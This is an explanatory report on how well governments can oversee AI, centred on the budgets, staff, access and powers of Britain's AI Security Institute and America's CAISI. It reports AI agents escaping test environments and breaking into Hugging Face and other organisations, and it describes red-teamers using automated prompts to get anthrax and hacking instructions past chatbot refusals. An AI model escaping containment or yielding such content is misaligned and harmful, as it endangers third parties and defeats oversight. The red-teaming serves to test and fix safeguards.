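# How the capacity of governments to oversee AI differs across major jurisdictions

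## What the capacity to oversee AI consists of, and how to compare it

Government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of making rules for AI systems, examining the systems, and intervening when a company breaks the rules or a system proves dangerous. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions. It describes a binding risk-based law in the European Union, a comprehensive AI statute in South Korea, no comprehensive federal statute in the United States, and a reliance on existing sector regulators in the United Kingdom. These laws are public, but it is much harder to find out what a government could do next month about a particular AI model, which depends on whether it employs people able to test the model and whether the company would give them access to it.

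Frontier models are the hardest to oversee. These are general-purpose AI models (ones that handle many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier while its results on a broad set of general tests are no more than a year behind the best, so a model can drop out of the category because better ones have appeared. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold. Regulators often prefer to count the computing power used in training because this is easier to administer, but a count of the initial training run misses what developers gain from later rounds of training and from extra computing while the model runs. Because the frontier keeps moving, overseers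 may learn little about this year's models from last year's tests.

### Why reading a company's documents is not enough

A company that releases a frontier model usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues point out that such public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and an outsider cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The company also has an incentive to be lenient, because it is judging the safety of a product it wants to sell. Developers may also keep some systems from the public, running a model only in-house or offering a version with fewer safeguards to selected customers.

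Scrutinizing a model requires evaluation and verification, which can't be done just by reading documents. Evaluation measures what the model can do. For example, testers might ask it to write working attack code and see how far it gets. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's claim that it held back a release until its own tests were complete.

How much a tester can find depends on model access, meaning what the developer allows the tester to use. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and sees the answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the model's intermediate reasoning. White-box access includes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the architecture and the training data. The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, so testers need a version with the safeguards switched off to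 learn what the model could do for someone who got round the refusals.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, by how much the auditor must take on trust. An audit at the lowest level lasts a few weeks and relies heavily on the company's own statements. It can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but it misses gaps between written policy and daily practice. At the second level, auditors gather their own evidence over several months and can catch a company that reports only its favourable results. The upper two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. Many of the contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in arguing for more of them. Their list of what someone cannot learn from documents alone still seems right.

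Outside scrutiny of AI companies can be narrow. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that in the only external investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report.

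### State capacity

State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out what it has decided to do, as distinct from its legal authority to do it. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) shaped much of the current idea by distinguishing two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and put decisions into effect across the whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power without infrastructural power with the Red Queen, who could have anyone near her beheaded but posed little danger to subjects out of her sight. Leaders of modern democracies have less despotic power and cannot execute their opponents, but they have enough infrastructural power to tax nearly everyone's income at source.

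Mann's distinction between despotic and infrastructural power is useful here because a government may have the legal right to inspect a model but no staff who know how. Legal authority over AI companies is not quite despotic power, though, since statutes normally come out of negotiation, which despotic power bypasses. Mann also observes that the techniques behind infrastructural power, such as literacy, standard measures and fast communication, are not specific to the state and develop in society at large. Similarly, much of the skill and hardware for testing frontier models sits in the companies that build them, and a government has to hire, buy or borrow it. The 2018 article *Mann, war, and cyberspace* adds that infrastructural power is reciprocal, giving firms power over the state as well, and that it can be used for despotic ends.

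Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, takes up the infrastructural sense and asks how to measure it. He defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. He treats capacity as a combination of resources and the professional level of the staff. He rejects measuring it by results, because results also depend on things outside the government's control. Exam scores, for example, depend on pupils' families as well as on schools, and two states with equal regulatory capacity can get unequal results if society in one of them is better organised to resist. By the same reasoning, a year without a serious AI accident is poor evidence of a capable regulator, because the companies may have been careful or lucky.

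Robert Rotberg and Craig Boardman instead proposed judging governments by what they achieve, and Holt and Manning (2014), in *Fukuyama Is Right about Measuring State Quality*, weigh that proposal against Fukuyama's. In AI oversight, results are also hard to count because governments seldom publish their assessments of models.

Fukuyama's second dimension is autonomy, the room an agency has to decide how to do its job. The more orders politicians give it, and the more detailed those orders are, the less autonomy it has. He argues that quality rises with autonomy up to a point and then falls, so an agency works badly if it has a rule for every step or if it sets its own goals. The best level of autonomy depends on capacity. Trained professionals do better with wide discretion, while a weak or corrupt agency needs tighter rules. He also wants to measure each agency separately, because averages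 hide "islands of excellence" like those researchers had found in the Brazilian state. If a country had an excellent testing laboratory and a very poor regulator, a single national score would hide the difference.

Critics replied that Fukuyama focuses too much on governments and overlooks private governance, according to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013). This objection matters for AI because companies and non-profits do much of the testing. But Fukuyama does allow for a good agency to work closely with private bodies, as long as it can judge when to do so, which requires expertise within the agency.

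### Six components

A government's capacity to oversee AI consists of people, money, technical means, access to models, legal powers, and the willingness to use those powers.

The most important people are technical staff, who build, test or analyse AI systems, and they are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that dedicated safety evaluators of frontier AI probably numbered only a few hundred full-time employees, counting non-profits and government-backed institutes together. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to fixed government pay scales and slow hiring, and expects competing private bodies to cope better than a single regulator. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a different concern about the shortage, which is that enforcement of the EU AI Act depends on talent in Brussels and in the authorities of every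 member state. Buying AI services does not necessarily fill the gap, since access to a service need not give a public agency the expertise to inspect it (*Who Can Change Course?*, 2026).

Money pays for staff, computing and outside contractors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level and $1 million or more at the second, and that continuous auditing costs several million dollars a year. They call these figures loose. Even so, a body with a budget of a few million dollars a year would have to choose which models to examine.

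Technical means are computing power and test tools. A national supercomputer is weak evidence of capacity by itself because, as Prabhakar and colleagues observe, performance figures describe the machine, and only the access rules show who can use it. How far technical means can make up for poor access to a model is an open question, which Goyal and colleagues tried to measure. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make, and how much of the model they could see. For estimating whether a simple classifier treats two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false response, internal access was decisive. For spotting lies by four large language models, access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit. Two of the three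 tasks used toy models, so the measured trade-offs will not carry over to, say, a search for weapons-related abilities in a frontier model. The experiment does make it doubtful that more computing power can always replace internal access.

Model access is a separate part of capacity because governments cannot always buy it. Developers mostly grant it voluntarily and keep much of the control over its terms. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid findings that would endanger their access to the next model.

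Legal powers can remove that dependence if they allow a government to demand information, order a test, fine a company or stop a release. But a statute may create a duty and leave the rules for applying it to be written later. Its wording may also fail to cover important events. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues write that its definition is so narrow that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger the duty. Some of the public comments in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggested that rules could be useless or even harmful where the state lacks the capacity to administer them.

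Willingness is the hardest of the six to measure. Fukuyama notes that the United States showed in both world wars that it could collect far more tax than it does in peacetime, so the peacetime rate reflects a choice and not a limit. Similarly, a regulator that has never demanded access to a model may be unable or unwilling to do so. Evidence of willingness has to come from what regulators do, such as the requests they send, the tests they order and the penalties they impose. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 31, 2026. One of its indicators combines organisation, investment, "willingness to govern" and implementation capacity, and it found relatively stable arrangements on that indicator in only seven countries. The combined indicator is hard to use because a rich government that does not want to regulate and a willing one with no money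 could get the same grade.

### Three kinds of body

Regulators have legal powers over companies. Examples include the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Much of a regulator's work is legal and administrative, so a regulator with a large staff may still have few people who test AI models.

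An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to compel developers. The best-known examples are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both do pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a 2025 paper, accepts that much of the most advanced testing will stay inside companies but argues that governments need their own testing practice to oversee those companies effectively. It also concedes that more capacity increases the risk of abuse.

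A state research institute is a publicly funded laboratory or technical centre that works for a ministry or regulator but is not itself one. China and South Korea both rely on such institutes. Their engineers are not on a regulator's payroll, so a comparison can easily miss them and understate the state's capacity. Counting everyone at a large general-purpose laboratory, however, would greatly overstate it.

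### Rules for comparing figures

Prabhakar and colleagues do not combine national estimates of AI talent into one ranking, because the sources define AI occupations differently. They also report older datasets under their original years. The same precautions should apply to figures for oversight bodies.

Governments tend to announce multi-year funding totals, which are larger than annual budgets. The money allotted to a body is only an upper limit, so its spending is a better measure of what it has bought. Total staff counts include lawyers, policy advisers and administrators, who may be indispensable but cannot test a model. Announced posts can stay unfilled for years because so few people are qualified. Each figure also needs a date, since a new body can double in size within months.

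Suppose that a government founds an AI testing institute. All the figures below describe it correctly at the end of its first year.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 120 million | Money announced, for four years |
| 30 million | Money allotted for the first year |
| 15 million | Money spent in the first year |
| 200 people | Posts announced |
| 110 people | All staff in post |
| 45 people | Technical staff in post |

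The largest money figure is eight times the smallest, and the largest staff figure is more than four times the smallest. The gap is even wider for money per person. Dividing the announced 120 million by the 45 technical staff gives about 2.7 million per person, while dividing the 15 million spent by the 110 people in post gives about 136,000, roughly a twentieth as much. Only the second calculation compares one year's spending with the staff it supported, and even that is slightly off because some of the 110 will have joined late in the year.

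A neighbouring country might have an institute that spent 40 million in the same year and has 80 staff in post, 60 of them technical. The neighbour's institute is the larger one by money spent and technical staff in post, but a newspaper that compares the new institute's 120 million and 200 posts with the neighbour's 40 million and 80 staff will report that the new institute is about three times the size.

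## United Kingdom: a well-funded testing institute without legal powers

The United Kingdom has put much of its expertise on frontier models into AISI, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI tests models before and after release and pays its researchers far more than most civil servants earn. It has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests.

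### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. In June 2023 he launched the Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million, a figure that Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* takes from the Center for Future Generations. The team was small at first, with 14 researchers according to a ministerial answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*.

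On November 2, 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak made the taskforce permanent and named it the AI Safety Institute. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, stayed on as chair. The institute's remit was then very broad. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

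The Labour government narrowed the institute's remit in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, but that is hard to reconcile with its 2023 remit, which included bias. AISI's staff numbers since then reflect its capacity to examine security risks, and are a poor guide to whether the British state could find out if a recruitment tool discriminates against women.

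### What the published sums cover

Ministers, officials and journalists have put at least five different sums on AISI. British financial years run from April to March.

| Sum | Source of the figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | Launch of the taskforce, 2023 | None given |
| £66 million | DSIT budget | 2025/26 |
| £240 million | Spending Review, June 2025 | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| £360 million | New York Times, May 2026 | None given |
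| £120 million (additional) | Budget, October 2026 | None given |

DSIT's (2025) plan gives AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, and those four years make up the £240 million. A footnote explains that the money is meant to maintain current operations. The plan therefore cuts the annual budget by about 9%, before inflation, even though the £240 million was the largest single sum that AISI had received. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that sum as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page still listed £66 million per financial year, although the plan for the year that had begun in April was £60 million. DSIT warns that its figures are only a guide and that it may move money between years.

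The government announced the £120 million on October 24, 2026, four days before the Budget, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) calls the money "additional" but gives no period for it, although it spreads £23 million for a separate AI Economics Institute over three years. If the £120 million also covers three years, from April 2027 to March 2030, AISI's annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. If it covers two years, the budget will double to £120 million. Either increase reverses the earlier cut.

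Adding £240 million and £120 million gives £360 million, which is also the New York Times figure. But the newspaper printed its figure five months before the Budget, so it must come from some other calculation. In December 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* credited the Budget with another £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's share is part of that wider effort, so adding the two together would count it twice.

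These figures are all allocations, and AISI may have spent less. The institute also has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. This access helps a great deal with testing, but the machines also serve other users and their cost isn't part of AISI's budget.

### How many people work there

Transformer reported that AISI had about 250 employees in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical staff. The latest count, in DSIT's annual report of July 2026, covers only technical staff and puts them at "over a 100" (DSIT, 2026), as AISI's own page did in June. The New York Times wrote in May 2026 that AISI had "roughly 100 employees" in all, but it probably mistook the number of technical staff for the total, since nothing else suggests that AISI had lost more than half its people.

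The technical team grew from 14 to about 90 in roughly two years, then added perhaps a dozen or two in the following year, as one would expect from a budget designed to maintain current operations. The £66 million budget for 2025/26 works out to about £264,000 for each of 250 employees. This is well above anyone's salary because the budget also covers costs such as computing and the more than £15 million in research grants that AISI has been distributing.

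In August 2025, about 160 of the institute's 250 employees worked in non-technical areas such as policy, operations and strategy. Some of them came from the Prime Minister's office or the national security agencies. The hundred or so technical staff are therefore the right group to compare with other countries' testing teams.

### How AISI hires

AISI competes for staff with companies that can pay a technical employee more than $1 million a year. In response, it pays technical employees a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which arrives in the same pay packet and can be spent on anything, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page.

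A recent advert shows how this works. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* vacancy, which closed on September 30, 2026, was for researchers and engineers who attack the safeguards of frontier models to find weaknesses. It lists these salaries:

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
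| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

Someone hired at level 7 receives a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395, for a total of £145,000. AISI also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base salary, or about £21,600. The same rate on the full £145,000 would cost about £42,000, so raising pay through the allowance costs the government less than raising the base salary. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so their pay differs only in the allowance.

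The advert places the job outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data specialists, on the grounds that it requires deep expertise in frontier AI, but pay is still capped at £145,000 for everyone except senior leaders. An engineer on $1 million at an AI company would earn about five times as much, and the New York Times found that many of AISI's staff had turned down packages of several million dollars. Some described their time there as a "tour of duty". AISI's pay is evidently high enough to attract people who already want to do the work. AISI also offers things few employers can, such as access to several companies' unreleased models and the freedom to publish.

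The other big exception is that AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Applicants for its non-technical posts must meet the civil service nationality rules, which favour people with Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who came from Harvard, leads the Misuse Red Team with Eric Winsor. But security vetting limits how much this exception helps. The two more common clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every role needs a clearance, but a researcher who has just arrived from California may have to wait before working on the more sensitive projects.

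The institute's hiring process resembles a technology company's. Technical candidates send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding task, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders.

Those leaders have mostly come from outside the ordinary civil service. In June 2026 the chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Such recruitment brings conflicts of interest. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, so he missed a large rise in its value.

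Staffing AISI with people on tours of duty also means that it has to keep replacing them. In October 2026 its job board was inviting expressions of interest in the post of research director. By late November AISI had two new directors, and its website listed Irving as a former chief scientist. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung had given up her full-time job for personal reasons to become vice-chair. It is too early to know how well the new leaders will do.

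AISI's adverts also promise "direct lines to No. 10", the Prime Minister's office. For a year, one person had such a line. Under the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), Leung reported to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary and divided her time between Downing Street and AISI. AISI kept its access after that year. On November 30, 2026, it published a letter from its new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the letter's conclusions to a parliamentary committee the same day, and few bodies with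 a hundred technical staff can get a finding to the head of government so quickly.

### Why another unit in the same department could not hire

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) builds AI tools for civil servants. Ministers set it up in November 2023, the month the taskforce became an institute, and both bodies are now part of DSIT. It is a useful comparison because it needs engineers with similar skills to the institute's, although it does not oversee AI companies.

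In the financial year ending March 2025, i.AI spent £5 million of its £12 million budget, including £3.7 million on salaries. It had 46 employees at the start of June 2025, although the government had promised 70. These figures come from a Financial Times investigation, summarised in Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025). DSIT attributed the underspend mainly to "delays in recruitment" in response to a freedom of information request, but then told the press that it did not recognise the claims about hiring problems.

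Pay may have been the cause. The average salary at i.AI was £67,300, almost double the civil service median of £35,680, but it would fall in the lowest band of AISI's 2026 advert. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different years and the i.AI average covers all its staff, but a good engineer choosing between the two would probably have seen a large difference. A lack of interest doesn't seem to have been the cause, since a person familiar with the matter said recent posts had attracted nearly 250 applications.

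AISI also started with far more money and the Prime Minister's personal backing, and Hogarth told Transformer that its founders designed it to work like a startup inside government. Transformer also cites its freedom to recruit abroad. The work itself may matter as much as any of this, because only a handful of employers offer the chance to test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, compared with thousands for building software that summarises documents.

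The civil service's ordinary rules probably caused the slow hiring at i.AI, and AISI probably avoided it because ministers exempted it from enough of those rules. Two cases are too few to show which exemption mattered most. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to i.AI, because the evidence against it is an underspend and the evidence for AISI is a headcount, and AISI may have underspent too. i.AI still built tools despite its slow hiring. By July 2026, several departments were using Redbox, which searches and summarises official documents, and Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations.

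### What the testers can do

By its department's count, AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by 2026. One of its published evaluations measures how quickly open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them, catch up with the best commercial models at hacking. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and suspend the accounts of people who make them. Nobody can do this for a model that runs on an attacker's own computer, so any dangerous skill an open-weight model acquires stays permanently available.

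The AI Security Institute tested the cyber abilities of leading open and closed models to measure how far the open ones lag. It matched new open models with earlier closed models that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If this is right, defenders now have about half a year between the release of a closed model with a new hacking ability and the arrival of an open model with the same ability that anyone can misuse.

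The result rests on only two open models, and release dates are an imperfect measure of progress. If companies kept their best closed models in-house for longer before releasing them, open models would appear to be catching up even if they had not improved any faster. Governments still need estimates like this to decide how urgently to patch their systems, and producing them takes a team that can run many models through the same demanding tests.

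AISI's hardest cyber tests require long chains of actions. One is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. A long chain tests reliability as well as knowledge. If a model succeeded at each step 95% of the time and any failure ended the attempt, it would complete all 32 steps only about 19% of the time. Raising its success rate per step to 98% would lift that to about 52%. Real models can often retry a failed step, so these numbers are only an illustration of how a small improvement in a model can turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually works. In spring 2026, AISI found that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish the 32-step attack much more quickly than a person.

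A New York Times reporter watched four members of the red team ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. It refused, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it produced a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Davies said the companies then try to fix the problem and report back. AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested.

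### What AISI cannot do

AISI cannot force a company to hand over a model or block or delay a release. If it found a serious danger that the developer refused to fix, it could warn ministers or the public but could not issue an order. In a March 2026 answer printed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described AISI's work as collaboration that lets companies and government share information.

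There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because a company may be more open with a team that helps fix its product than with an inspector who might fine it. The number of models AISI has tested suggests that developers value the help. But AISI keeps its access only as long as others allow it. In September 2026 it lost access to some unreleased American models after President Trump asked companies to hold them back until US laboratories had tested them, and it regained access by October, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

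Accounts also differ on how much access AISI has to the models' inner workings and development. The New York Times wrote that its researchers get no information about how companies train and create the top models, while AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies describe their safety methods but keep their training recipes to themselves. AISI would then lack the white-box access that some tests require. Outsiders can't easily check, because AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

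Labour promised in its election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By December 2025 the government had not introduced a bill, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained. The article proposed making AISI the regulator because of its technical expertise. This would give the people who understand the models the power to act on their findings, but it would end the informal relationship through which AISI has gained access so far. A regulator with statutory powers might not need companies' goodwill to get access to models on sale in Britain. It is less clear that a British law could reach an unreleased model on a server in the United States.

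### The regulators that have powers

Britain relies on existing regulators to apply the law to AI. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, and the Information Commissioner enforces data protection law. Both can open investigations and impose fines, which AISI cannot do.

On May 20, 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether the government should review its voluntary approach. The minister replied that a number of those images were illegal under existing law and that the government would enforce it, according to Westminster Brief. Such enforcement comes after the harm. A regulator could have anticipated the problem only if someone had examined the system beforehand, and AISI could not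 have stopped its release whatever it found.

Ofcom and the Information Commissioner would need enough staff who can test AI, not just draft codes or handle complaints, to examine such a system themselves. AISI has a hundred technical staff, but there is no dated count for either regulator, so their technical capacity is unknown. Their need for it is growing because DSIT has been legislating to make chatbots comply with the Online Safety Act, and AISI gave up its focus on bias in 2025. The Treasury's October 2026 list of AI measures includes money for AISI, cyber defence and a biosecurity laboratory, but none earmarked for either regulator.

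### The proposals of autumn 2026

On October 12, 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations during testing, Narayan announced plans for stronger legal protections. The government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the amendments would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses and ensure that the serious ones could be properly reviewed. AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and a government department would also work out how to contain AI agents that had got out of control.

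Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said little of this committed the government to anything. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she said ministers had promised to consider, explore and look at various measures, with "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even the reporting duty, which she called the most modest item, might apply only to operators of essential services that had suffered an attack.

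This last objection is serious. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment and breaks into a hospital's network. If only the hospital has to report, the government will learn that an intruder got in and what it damaged. The developer would have no duty to share its records of which model was involved, what it had been told to do and how it escaped. If the agent escaped but did no harm, there would be no victim to report it, even though the government says it wants to hear about near misses.

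The Budget later that month added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents (Professional Security, 2026). The unit will need developers' records to investigate these incidents, so its usefulness will depend heavily on whether it has the legal power to demand them. It will also need staff who understand how AI agents behave. AISI was recruiting for work on "agentic controls and forensics" in October, and there are perhaps only a few hundred specialist evaluators in the world, so the two bodies may compete for the same people.

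The package also includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using models made by OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits may well be good value, but they leave a government laboratory dependent on two of the companies that AISI tests.

As of December 1, 2026, the government had promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Downing Street, the bill covers essential services such as health, energy and water, adds data centres and managed IT providers, and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. The only amendment Downing Street mentioned, which followed an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, would commit the government to reviewing whether the rules should also cover its own services. Burnham wants other countries to agree that developers should report incidents quickly and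 let independent experts check their work. At home, he has asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help evaluating their models.

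## United States: a small civilian testing centre beside large security agencies

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, does similar work with far less money and, like AISI, has no legal power over developers. But most of the companies it tests are based in the United States, and other parts of the government have powers over them. In 2026 the White House used some of those powers while telling CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

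### A testing centre inside a standards agency

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 to distance it from regulation, though its main work changed little, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In autumn 2026 it officially became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the order.

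NIST's official page, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, gives the centre the lead on unclassified tests of AI abilities that threaten national security, such as hacking and the design of biological or chemical weapons. CAISI also looks for hidden backdoors in foreign models and represents American companies' interests against "burdensome" foreign regulation. This last task is closer to trade policy than to safety, and AISI has no published task like it.

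Companies give CAISI access under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them to match Trump's AI policy. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These provide for testing before and after release, joint research, and work in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies can join the tests. Meta is missing from Tom's Hardware's list of five participating developers, although the publication concluded that every major American developer was now taking part.

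CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. AISI says it has tested over 30 models, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because one model can go through several evaluations.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, which is the appropriation plus half of the loan. The loan covered nothing after September 2026, which may be why AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the budget at $10 million a year in November.

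The two figures also explain why estimates of the funding gap between CAISI and AISI differ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while AP puts it at about eight times. At roughly $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £66 million for 2025/26 is $88 million, or 5.9 times $15 million. Its planned £60 million for the following year is $80 million, or eight times $10 million.

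The available evidence supports only a rough estimate of CAISI's staff numbers. Transformer wrote in summer 2026 that AISI had more than three times as many staff. If AISI still had the 250 employees it had a year earlier, CAISI had at most about 80. The budget suggests a lower number. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so $15 million would pay for 43, with nothing left for computing. Junior staff cost less, and other agencies can lend people, so the true figure could be somewhat higher. Neither calculation shows how many of the staff are technical.

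For its estimate, IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. That is about the same as AISI's £145,000 cap, so a lower pay ceiling probably isn't the main reason CAISI is smaller. NIST can also use special hiring authorities to pay senior researchers more. Even so, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the federal cap and senior researchers at least five times the cap.

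CAISI has nevertheless hired well. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer describes its staff as among the strongest technical people in Washington. CAISI has had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to run CAISI, and the White House removed him after four days. Officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and in November the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director. After the federal job cuts of 2025, a researcher with a company offer might reasonably doubt that a job at CAISI would last.

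### The executive order of June 2, 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks without human help. According to IFP, the White House hastily formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in bank heads. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the main role in testing models' cyber abilities to agencies other than CAISI.

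The order requires the Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA, the signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps protect civilian networks) to develop a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at cyber operations. Their agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The government has a window to review models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. The NSA director then decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

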